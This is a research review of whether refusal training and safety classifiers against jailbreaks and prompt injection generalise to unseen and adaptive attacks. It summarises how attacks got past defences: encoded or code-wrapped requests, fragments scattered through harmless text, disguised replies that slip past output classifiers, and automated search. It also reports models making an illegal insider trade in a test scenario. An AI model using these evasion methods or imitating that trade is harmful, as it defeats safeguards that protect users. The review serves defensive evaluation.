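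The raw success rates are hard to compare because the attacks were not equally strong to begin with. Without any defence, the unfamiliar attacks worked on Llama 3 8B 13.8% of the time on average, against 9.2% for the familiar benchmark, so a higher rate on unfamiliar attacks after training would be weak evidence that the training had failed to carry over. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the unfamiliar attacks succeeded less often than the familiar ones. The table therefore uses a fairer measure, the percentage by which each defence reduced the original success rate. It gives this reduction for the familiar benchmark and then for the average of the eight unfamiliar ones, calculated from the rates in the paper. A negative number means that attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it.

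| Defence | What it does | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Trains the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers | 59% / 50% | 58% / 61% | 76% / 56% |
| NPO | Trains the model away from harmful answers | 98% / 74% | 91% / 84% | 63% / 50% |
| TA | Edits the model's weights to make it safer | 52% / 43% | 86% / 64% | 62% / 33% |
| CB | Disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content | 4% / 33% | 87% / 74% | 0% / 5% |
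| RB | Adds a further training objective to CB | 96% / 43% | 96% / 88% | 57% / 53% |
| XB | Separates harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from harmful ones | −16% / 3% | 84% / 71% | −7% / 5% |
| WHP | Replaces words connected with harmful content | −2% / 5% | −2% / −3% | 1% / −4% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method | Tries to limit refusals of harmless prompts | 12% / 25% | 63% / 68% | −4% / 5% |

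In 15 of the 24 combinations, the defence cut the success rate on the familiar benchmark by more than half. In 13 of those 15, it did less well on the unfamiliar attacks. The median difference was about 13 percentage points, and the largest was 53, for RB on Llama. Small differences may be noise. On Mistral, for example, TA's success rate on the familiar benchmark averaged 5.35% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.93 points.

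Nearly all of this shortfall comes from two of the eight unfamiliar benchmarks. In one, the attacker hides the request inside a programming task, and in the other, encodes it as a string of characters. On Llama, RB reduced the average success rate of the other six attacks by 89%, close to the 96% reduction on the familiar benchmark, but the success rate of the encoded attack rose from 15% to 25%. Without the two disguised attacks, the reduction is larger on unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar benchmark in 10 of the 15 combinations.

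This pattern needs testing on new data, because choosing which attacks to leave out after seeing the results is a weak method. But the pattern fits an explanation known as mismatched generalisation, in which a model may learn to understand disguised text from its general training while its safety training covers only ordinary language. The model would then resist new attacks more easily when they keep the request in ordinary language than when they change its form.

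### High refusal rates can be misleading

A defence that refuses everything will appear to generalise perfectly, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested the models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The original Llama model refused 40% of these. It refused 76% with RB and 90% with NPO, the defence that did best on unfamiliar attacks. Part of the two defences' apparent resistance to new attacks therefore came from refusing more often in general.

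This problem is even harder to notice with disguised requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same subjects, with the letters replaced by similar-looking characters. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the disguised harmful requests and 99% of the disguised harmless ones, so its refusals of the harmful ones don't show that its training generalised. In plain text, it had refused 92% of the harmful requests and only 10% of the harmless ones. Qwen 2.5 7B was much better at telling the disguised requests apart, refusing 91% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones, but a benchmark made up only of harmful requests would have ranked Llama first.

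The disguise doesn't always have this effect. With another set of unusual characters, Qwen refused 86% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones, separating the two nearly as well as it did in plain text.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tracked one model through a published three-stage training process. From the first stage to the last, the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in disguised text. The model remained worse at judging disguised requests, but it improved by almost the same amount on both. So this training didn't overfit to plain text, in the sense of helping more there than on disguised text; the gap had existed from the start. Over the same stages, the refusal rate for disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, so a test that left out the harmless requests would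 not have shown the improvement.

All four models were small, and the tests measured whether a model refused, not whether its answers would help an attacker. The results still show that a refusal rate on new attacks is hard to interpret unless researchers also send harmless requests in the same form as the attacks.

### Training on plain requests alone

The best evidence against overfitting comes from *AttentionSwitch*, a defence by Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026). It leaves the language model itself unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of about a fifth of the model's attention heads, which relate each word to the words before it. Training uses as few as 30 examples, half of them harmful.

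Obidov and colleagues trained one version of each of five open models on three families of harmful prompt: plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and GCG attacks. They trained another version only on plain requests. They then tested both on 2,115 new prompts from nine attack types. Averaged over the five models, the version trained on all three families rejected 96.58% of the attacks, and the version trained on plain requests rejected 96.44%. Training on GCG attacks alone gave 97.18%, and training on human-written jailbreaks alone gave 98.32%. Training on more families made no clear difference when the total number of examples stayed the same.

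The undefended models already rejected about 71% of the attacks, so the plain-request version stopped most of the remainder. The average includes plain requests, which that version had trained on, but its rejection rate on the other eight attack types also rose, from about 69% to 96%, so the improvement carried over to attacks absent from the training data. General over-refusal doesn't explain the result. The plain-request version answered 98.5% of ordinary requests, compared with about 99.1% for the undefended models, and refused 10.3% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, compared with about 8.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 30 examples also reached 96% rejection, but those models answered only about 25% of harmless requests.

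But Obidov and colleagues didn't test harmless requests in the format of the attacks. A model could therefore have learned to refuse strangely formatted requests and still have done well on their harmless prompts. This seems less likely for the version trained on plain requests, because its training included no strangely formatted harmful examples, but the test that Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend would show whether it happened.

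The attacks in the main test also appear to have been fixed in advance. In a separate test, Obidov and colleagues developed GCG and PAIR attacks directly against the defended models. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites a request after reading the replies. The figures for undefended models are identical in both tests, as one would expect if the researchers had built the main test's GCG and PAIR attacks against undefended models and then reused them against the defended ones.

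The version of AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests rejected about 95% of the fixed GCG and PAIR attacks, but 85% when the researchers developed the attacks against the defence. That was still better than the undefended models, which rejected 59%. A developer who used only the fixed attacks would have estimated the attackers' success rate at about 5%, roughly a third of the 15% measured with the stronger attacks.

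The study therefore supports only the conclusion that training on one kind of harmful request can protect a model against many other kinds, as long as the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. All nine attack types drew on existing public benchmarks, and none used the kind of encoding that caused most of the shortfall in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' experiment.

### Could leaked test prompts make a model look worse?

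Overfitting normally makes test results look too good. Libert and Henselmans (2026), in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, claim that leaked safety tests can have the opposite effect, because a model whose training data includes a well-known test prompt may become more likely to misbehave on that prompt.

*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, the full version of Libert and Henselmans's study for the Aithos Foundation, uses a single scenario in which a model that trades shares gets a chance to trade on inside information. Other researchers had published the original prompt in November 2023. Libert and Henselmans wrote 200 variants describing the same situation, some close to the original length and others much shorter or longer. They ran each prompt 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

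Llama 3.3 made the trade in more than 85% of runs on the published prompt, but almost never on much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs on the published prompt and almost never on much shorter or much longer versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 were trained on data from after the prompt was published, so Libert and Henselmans suspect that exposure to the prompt created a blind spot.

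The design can't establish that exposure to the prompt in training made models fail most often near its published version. Libert and Henselmans inferred exposure from the models' training dates, some of which are only community estimates, and they didn't compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the prompt. Some models whose training data ended before the prompt appeared showed the same pattern. For those models, Libert and Henselmans suggest that the prompt's length, structure and framing happen to be good at producing bad behaviour. This could also explain the newer models' failures.

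The results for the newer models are also evidence against memorised wording. Qwen 3 failed about as often on variants of similar length as on the original. Llama 3.3 failed often on long variants and ones of similar length, and was reliable only on much shorter ones. A shorter prompt may leave out some of the pressure to make the trade. There may also be a selection effect, because the prompt became known for often making GPT-4 misbehave, and one would expect most rewritten versions to do so less often.

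Even if the claim is true, the rule on red-team queries prevents a different kind of leak. A web page about the insider-trading test might describe a model making the illegal trade, and another model that learned from the page could copy that behaviour. A developer who trains on red-team queries instead pairs each harmful query with a refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this, and their model became much better at refusing the attack. The Aithos study is a reason not to assume that every leak improves a score, but it is too weak to show that leaks lower scores.

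### Which kinds of overfitting the evidence shows

None of these experiments gives good evidence that refusal training overfits to exact wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fine-tuned model refused past-tense versions of requests it had never seen, and AttentionSwitch needed only 15 plain harmful requests to improve results on hundreds of other prompts. Developers should therefore worry more about the methods behind a red team's queries than about their exact wording.

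How well refusal training carries over to new attack strategies and families depends on how far they depart from the training data. Protection carried over well to many attacks that kept the request in ordinary language, but poorly to requests hidden in code or encoded text. However, simply changing the tense of a request defeated several models from 2024, so protection did not extend to all ordinary-language attacks. The results for R2D2 and for human attackers are consistent with this pattern, but they lack the baselines needed to show how much of the weakness came from training on particular attacks.

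The experiments barely test the other forms of overfitting. The past-tense study trained and tested on different requests, but it drew both sets from the same benchmark. None of the studies trained a safeguard on graded transcripts and then changed the graders. Nor did any train a model on one red team's queries and then compare that team's success with a new team's, which would test the rule most directly. Until someone makes that comparison, the case for withholding a red team's queries from refusal training rests partly on analogy with experiments on other kinds of machine-learning data, such as those in which language models did worse on questions by unfamiliar writers.

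## Do classifier defences carry over to prompts they have not seen?

A classifier is separate from the assistant, so a developer can retrain it on new attacks without changing the assistant. But a classifier trained on a red team's queries could overfit to them, just as an assistant trained to refuse those queries could.

### How developers train a classifier and set its threshold

To train an input classifier, a developer collects prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, and adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. An output classifier learns from labelled replies in the same way. The classifier gives each new text a score, and the system blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless texts.

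*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LEG, a small input classifier. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, one version of LEG caught 89.5% of the harmful prompts (its recall), but only 54% of the prompts it flagged were harmful (its precision). Researchers often combine recall and precision into an F1 score, which is high only when both are high. Islam and Surdeanu raised LEG's F1 score from about 67% to 75% without further training by choosing a better threshold on separate data.

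A classifier can therefore seem to fail on new attacks when the only problem is that its threshold is wrong for them. Recall on new attacks, like refusal rates, is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts that the classifier flags.

### Learning the marks of an attack

Labels show a classifier which prompts are harmful but not why, so it may learn to flag fiction or violent words. If it learns to flag violent words, it may miss harmful prompts that avoid them and block harmless prompts that contain them.

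Islam and Surdeanu tested for wrongly flagged harmless prompts with XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. One version of LEG flagged 40% of the harmless questions after training on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, but only 5.6% after training on WildGuardMix. The design was the same both times, so the difference came from the training data.

A classifier that uses only single words gives a more direct test. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences, including a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its only input was the set of words and punctuation marks in a prompt, without their order. They trained it on the same data as three transformer classifiers, which process each word in context, and tested all four on unused prompts from the training datasets and on prompts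 from other datasets. The false-alarm rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Classifier | Recall, familiar datasets | Recall, other datasets | False alarms, familiar datasets | False alarms, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

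The forest lost more than a third of its recall on the other datasets, while DeBERTa lost about 5 points. One would expect this if single words identify familiar attacks better than new ones. But DeBERTa also flagged harmless prompts about seven times as often as the forest did, and a stricter threshold would have lowered its recall.

The forest's threshold explains some of its poor result. Zizzo and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On the other datasets it was 0.951 for the forest and 0.945 for BERT, so the forest still ranked prompts about as well as BERT. A lower threshold would have caught some of the attacks it missed. However, the AUC also includes thresholds that would block far too many harmless prompts, so it doesn't show that the two would work equally well in practice.

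The other datasets may also have been harder. The researchers did not train Llama Guard 2, a ready-made classifier from Meta, yet its recall fell by a similar amount, from 73.3% to 49.7%. The recall of IBM's Granite Guardian rose from 91.6% to 94.4%. The forest's fall of 22 points is therefore not a measure of its overfitting. Zizzo and colleagues leave two possibilities open. Public datasets may cover the variety of jailbreaks well enough, in which case simple classifiers are competitive, or researchers may lack the data to show that larger guardrails generalise better.

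### A fall from 91% to 34%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails, meaning ready-made classifiers for harmful prompts. They came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, along with one community version of a Meta model. Each guardrail judged 1,445 prompts once, 1,300 from public collections and 145 newly written for the study. Many of these new prompts posed as business or research questions.

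Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. All nine guardrails for which Young reports separate figures did worse on the new prompts. Young considers Qwen3Guard's result consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks, perhaps because its training data included the benchmark prompts (contamination).

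These accuracy figures overstate the fall for some guardrails, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guardrail that had learned nothing and let every prompt through would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a fall of 31 points.

A fairer comparison uses only the harmful prompts. Young doesn't report those results separately for each set, but we can estimate them from the published totals if we assume that each guardrail did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall. If it did worse on them, the estimate for new harmful prompts could be up to 7 points too low.

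| Guardrail | Accuracy, public / new | Harmful prompts caught, public / new (estimated) | Harmless prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 91% / 30% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% / 41.5% | 85% / 38% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% / 46.9% | 83% / 44% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% / 27.6% | 49% / 23% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% / 24.1% | 49% / 19% | 89.8% |
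| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% / 51.0% | 59% / 50% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% / 29.7% | 33% / 25% | 95.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | 50% / 49% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 22% / 19% | 97.3% |

For LlamaGuard-3-8B, the reported gap of 26 points shrinks to about 3. Qwen3Guard's gap remains, and even grows slightly, to about 61 points.

### Overfitting or harder prompts?

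Qwen3Guard did worse on the new prompts, but they differ from the public ones in other ways besides being new. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while many of the new ones hide their purpose behind a plausible professional reason. Young also acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack that were expected to succeed. A guardrail trained on neither set would probably still do worse on the new one.

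Some of the new prompts may not count as harmful under a guardrail's own policy. One of Young's example prompts is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering, and a company's security staff might well ask it. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but they were applying the study's idea of harm, and each guardrail's developer had its own.

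To separate these explanations, a researcher could vary novelty and difficulty independently. One test would use new prompts that are as openly harmful as the public ones, and another would use only the subtlest public prompts. Poor results on the new but open prompts would point to overfitting or contamination as the likelier cause, while poor results on the old but subtle ones would point to difficulty. Recht and colleagues tried something like the first test with images when they rebuilt old test sets by the original procedure. A better experiment would train two copies of one guardrail, one with the public prompts and one without, and run both copies on both sets. The prompts would be equally hard for the two copies, so any extra drop in the first copy's performance from public to new prompts would come from its training data.

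Without such an experiment, the other guardrails allow a rough comparison. Qwen3Guard caught 30% of the new harmful prompts, WildGuard 38% and Granite-Guardian-3.3 44%. The other two had done nearly as well as Qwen3Guard on public harmful prompts and on harmless ones, so one might expect harder prompts to affect all three about equally. Overfitting could explain why Qwen3Guard fell further, but so could a narrower definition of harm. The gap with WildGuard could also be due to chance, since Young puts the margin of error on the new set at about 8 points.

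All three guardrails shared most of the fall. Harder prompts would produce that pattern, but so would three developers training on the same public collections. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination and lists other possible causes, including differences between the two sets of prompts.

Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2 and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices for deployment because their gaps were small. This advice is doubtful because both caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and misjudged more than a third of the harmless ones. A small gap does not show that a guardrail works, since one that flagged prompts at random would have no gap.

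### Topics and datasets left out of training

Some experiments avoid much of this confusion by controlling the training data. Islam and Surdeanu picked four of WildGuardMix's risk topics at random and retrained LEG without any examples of them. They compared the retrained model with the version trained on all the data, using the same test prompts.

| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic left out |
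|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

On three of the topics, LEG did about as well as if it had trained on them. Related examples may have helped, since the training data still included a separate category for harmful misinformation. Copyright has less in common with the remaining topics, and a request to reproduce a book may contain no alarming words. If all the copyright test prompts were harmful, an F1 score of 62.2% means that LEG missed more than half of them, compared with under a quarter after full training.

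This is good evidence that a classifier can recognise harm on subjects absent from its training. It suggests that a classifier trained on one fixed list of harmful requests could often recognise requests from another. But the new topics came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the new prompts probably had a similar form. The experiment doesn't show whether LEG would recognise a new attack strategy.

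Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tested a more recent classifier, ARBITER, more widely in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write a short case for a prompt being safe and another for it being unsafe, then compare the two before deciding. They trained one version on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs.

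| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.2% | 84.2% | 71.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9% | 89.1% | 68.0% |
| ToxicChat | 78.9% | 73.4% | 82.3% |

Each column compares versions of the classifier on the same test prompts. Versions trained on a different dataset scored about 5 to 16 points lower than the version trained on the matching one. Comparing scores along a row would be misleading because the test sets differ in difficulty. The version trained on AEGIS2.0 scored 15 points lower on ToxicChat than on its own test set, but even the version trained on ToxicChat scored only 82.3% there.

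Part of the drop in performance comes from differences between datasets in what should be flagged. The version trained on WildGuardMix missed fewer harmful AEGIS2.0 prompts than the version trained on AEGIS2.0 (8% against 14%), but it flagged more of the harmless ones (38% against 13%). A different threshold might have suited that dataset better. The version trained on ToxicChat had a more serious problem on WildGuardMix. It missed 36% of the harmful prompts, against 14% for the version trained on WildGuardMix.

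Even separate datasets can overlap. When Islam and Surdeanu compared these three for their work on LEG, they found that about 10% of AEGIS2.0's test prompts contained nearly the same words as some WildGuardMix training prompt. They found almost no close matches in the other direction, so overlap least affects the result for ARBITER trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on WildGuardMix. ARBITER lost only 5 points in that test. Its miss rate was 16%, compared with 14% for the version trained on WildGuardMix, and its false-alarm rate was 12%, twice that version's rate.

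After training on WildGuardMix, ARBITER also caught 96% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreaks. Islam and colleagues count this as a test on unfamiliar data, but six researchers worked on both collections, so the two may be more alike than unrelated collections would be.

The extra reasoning helped less than the overall scores might suggest. After training on AEGIS2.0, ARBITER scored 84.4% on WildGuardMix, while an ordinary fine-tuned version of the same model, which gave its verdict without reasoning, scored 82.8%. When both were trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat, the ordinary version scored 3 points higher. ARBITER also took about ten times as long per prompt.

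### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

None of these tests involved people trying to break a particular classifier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a defence that Anthropic did test in this way. The name refers to a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content, which guides the production of the training data:

1. A model with no training in refusal writes requests covering the listed categories, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
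2. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and put them into known jailbreak formats.
3. The model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks of its own.
4. The developer adds ordinary harmless text to keep false alarms down.

The researchers then train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. The output classifier scores a reply as the assistant writes it and can stop it partway.

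Most of the attack strategies in this data therefore come from published or otherwise known techniques. Sharma and colleagues' description of the method doesn't list queries typed by human red teamers as a source of training data, but it withholds some details for security reasons, so it doesn't rule out their use.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level, often because red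 teamers had exploited the automatic grader. Some made the question sound almost innocent, and others drew out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version, focused on chemical weapons, that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. No new human red team attacked this version, so the paper's result of 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak applies only to the prototype.

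The improved version instead faced machine-assembled attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques not used to vary the training data. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the assistant alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. This is strong evidence of transfer to new static attacks, some of which were designed to get past classifiers. However, the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset. If they used the 5,681 attacks to do this, those attacks influenced tuning even though they were held out of training.

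Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty participants' prompts against a version built with the improved method, and this version did better than the prototype. They warn that the result may not be representative, because those red teamers had been attacking a different system.

### The successor and its red teaming

Later human testing found weaknesses that the static attacks had not revealed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a bounty programme that tested an input and an output classifier of the earlier design, with thresholds set for a low refusal rate. Red teamers submitted 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Four of the attacks got answers to all eight, after an average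 of 27 hours' work.

The attacks exploited two weaknesses. Some red teamers hid a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering its pieces through harmless text. Others got the assistant to answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the request, and these replies passed the output classifier because it checked only the reply. Both attacks worked partly because of the limited information available to each classifier, which more training examples would not have fully fixed.

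Anthropic responded by using the input classifier as an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request, without any special training for the new role. New red teaming against this version found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, about half the earlier rate. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the old rate would produce about four vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The only attack that got answers to all eight questions took 100 hours to find.

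A version that uses less compute sends every exchange to a small classifier and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger one. Red teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, but none of these got the model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

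The final system adds classifiers that read the assistant's internal activity while it writes. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Human red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and no attack obtained answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Unlike in the 2025 results, the refusal rate and the human red-teaming results come from the same system.

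Red teaming each version afresh avoids replaying old queries, but it is less clear how independent these tests were of earlier attacks. Cunningham and colleagues trained the first two versions on synthetic data, but earlier red-team findings could still have influenced that data. Anthropic also redesigned the system to stop two strategies that its red teamers had used, so any returning red teamers would have lost some of their advantage.

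The researchers did use red-team data to tune the two-stage version, which uses less compute. They set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of examples in Anthropic's internal red-teaming datasets. The rule Clymer and colleagues propose mentions only training, so it doesn't clearly forbid this, and tuning a threshold is a much milder step than training on the queries. But the share of those examples that the small classifier catches is no longer an independent measure of its strength.

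## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Most of the experiments on refusal training and classifiers used fixed attacks. Real attackers can revise an attack that fails, as can the red teamers in Clymer and colleagues' evaluation, so tests with adaptive attackers are closer to what a safety case needs.

### Held-out attacks and adaptive attacks

A developer keeps a held-out attack out of the training and tuning of the safeguards it will test. An attacker develops an adaptive attack against the particular defence under test, by trying inputs, watching the results and revising. "Held-out" therefore describes what the developer trained on, and "adaptive" describes how the attacker worked. A test can have either property without the other:

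| | Attacks fixed before the test | Attacks developed against the finished defence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on these attackers' queries | Rerunning the red team's old queries | Bringing the same red team back |
| The developer kept their queries out of training | Running a held-out attack set | Bringing in a red team whose queries never entered training |

The rule on red-team queries keeps a developer in the bottom row, but it doesn't make the attacks adaptive.

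A safeguard can pass a held-out test and fail an adaptive one because the held-out test measures the average success rate of attacks, while an adaptive attacker searches for the attacks that get through. Suppose a classifier misses 2% (an invented number) of the attacks in a large and varied held-out set. An attacker who submits 100 random attacks of the same kinds has an 87% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer tries, and can then reuse whatever worked.

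### The precedent in image classification

Researchers ran into this problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. An obvious defence is to train the classifier to label many altered images correctly. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that training on a fixed set of alterations did not generalise and quickly failed once attackers adapted. Training gave meaningful robustness only when developers kept creating new alterations against the classifier as it learned, and even then only to the kinds of alteration used in training.

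Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues' *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) are among the papers that broke published defences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. The title of the 2018 paper refers to defences that give an automated attack poor feedback. The attack's search then fails even though inputs that beat the defence still exist, which can mislead testers into thinking the defence is secure.

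### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences for language models. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

They tested two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI system reads while working for someone else.

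All the attackers followed the same cycle of proposing inputs, scoring them, keeping the best and revising. They did so in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that score well.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
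- More than 500 people attacked by hand in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

Defences that train a model on attacks did badly. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers on 100% of the HarmBench requests. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to resist injected instructions, had a reported success rate of 2% on the static benchmark AgentDojo, and the search attack raised this to 96%.

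Classifier defences, or filters, did little better. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor) and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office messages, and a filter could not have caught them without also flagging many harmless ones. Filters already reduced utility: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74% for utility on AgentDojo without a defence but only 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

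People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A red team of three or four people could therefore easily have missed attacks that the crowd found.

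### Would a novice do as well?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Clymer and colleagues' safety case, however, depends on how hard it would be for a novice to break the defence.

In some cases, a novice could make as many attempts as the search attack needed. The attack was limited to 800 queries per scenario, and the median successful search took between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. But against the filters, the search received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a public service would normally hide.

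The attacks on the two jailbreak defences required even more. The reinforcement-learning attack started from a private language model without safety training and gave it the method section of the paper describing the defence. Its score depended partly on the probability the target model assigned to a harmful answer, which many hosted assistants don't reveal. The attackers also didn't face account bans. The 100% result shows that static tests had badly overrated Circuit Breakers, but these advantages make it a poor guide to how many hours a novice would need.

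The competition gives a rough idea of how much effort a defence can add even if someone eventually breaks it. MELON, one of the injection defences, runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. On one task with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If submissions were independent, the average number needed for one success would rise from 9 to 250. But on one version of GPT-5, the success rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it. In the PromptGuard challenge, attacks on five of the six models succeeded more often with the defence than without it. These rates are noisy because people of different skill tried different challenges.

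### Training Gemini against injected instructions

Google DeepMind's study of its own models, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes between reusing an attack and adapting it to the defence. The study tested attacks that try to make an assistant send a user's private information to the attacker by hiding an instruction in something the assistant will read, such as an email or a calendar entry. Developing a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

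The researchers used three automated methods to develop attacks against the undefended model, then replayed those attacks against the same model with each of eight defences. Three of the four defences that change the prompt helped only slightly. The fourth, a warning placed after the untrusted text, worked much better.

They then ran the three methods again from scratch against each defended version. The new attack did at least as well as the replayed one in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, the replayed attack did better, perhaps because the defended model gave the search misleading feedback, as in the image research. A developer whose adaptive attack fails should also replay attacks from elsewhere before concluding that the defence is strong.

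Google DeepMind next trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks:

1. The researchers wrote varied conversations involving different tools and kinds of private information.
2. They used the three attack methods to find successful injections, and a language model to turn these into many thousands more.
3. They paired the successful injections with safe responses, in which the assistant ignores the injection and does what the user asked.
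4. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning.

Finally, they attacked the new model afresh. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 / 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 / 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP: a model rewrites attacks and keeps the best branches | 99.8% / 53.6% | 100% / 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic: one model writes attacks and another suggests improvements | 66.2% / 40.8% | 96.8% / 59.6% |
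| Beam Search: a program adds random text and keeps what helps | 74.8% / 4.2% | 98.6% / 0% |

The average of the six success rates fell from about 89% to 42%. The average for each tool fell by 47 percentage points, so the protection extended beyond the tool in the model's training data. But the protection depended heavily on the attack method, stopping Beam Search almost completely and barely affecting TAP on the calendar. TAP's best calendar attack took fewer queries to find on Gemini 2.5 (2,160) than on Gemini 2.0 (4,320).

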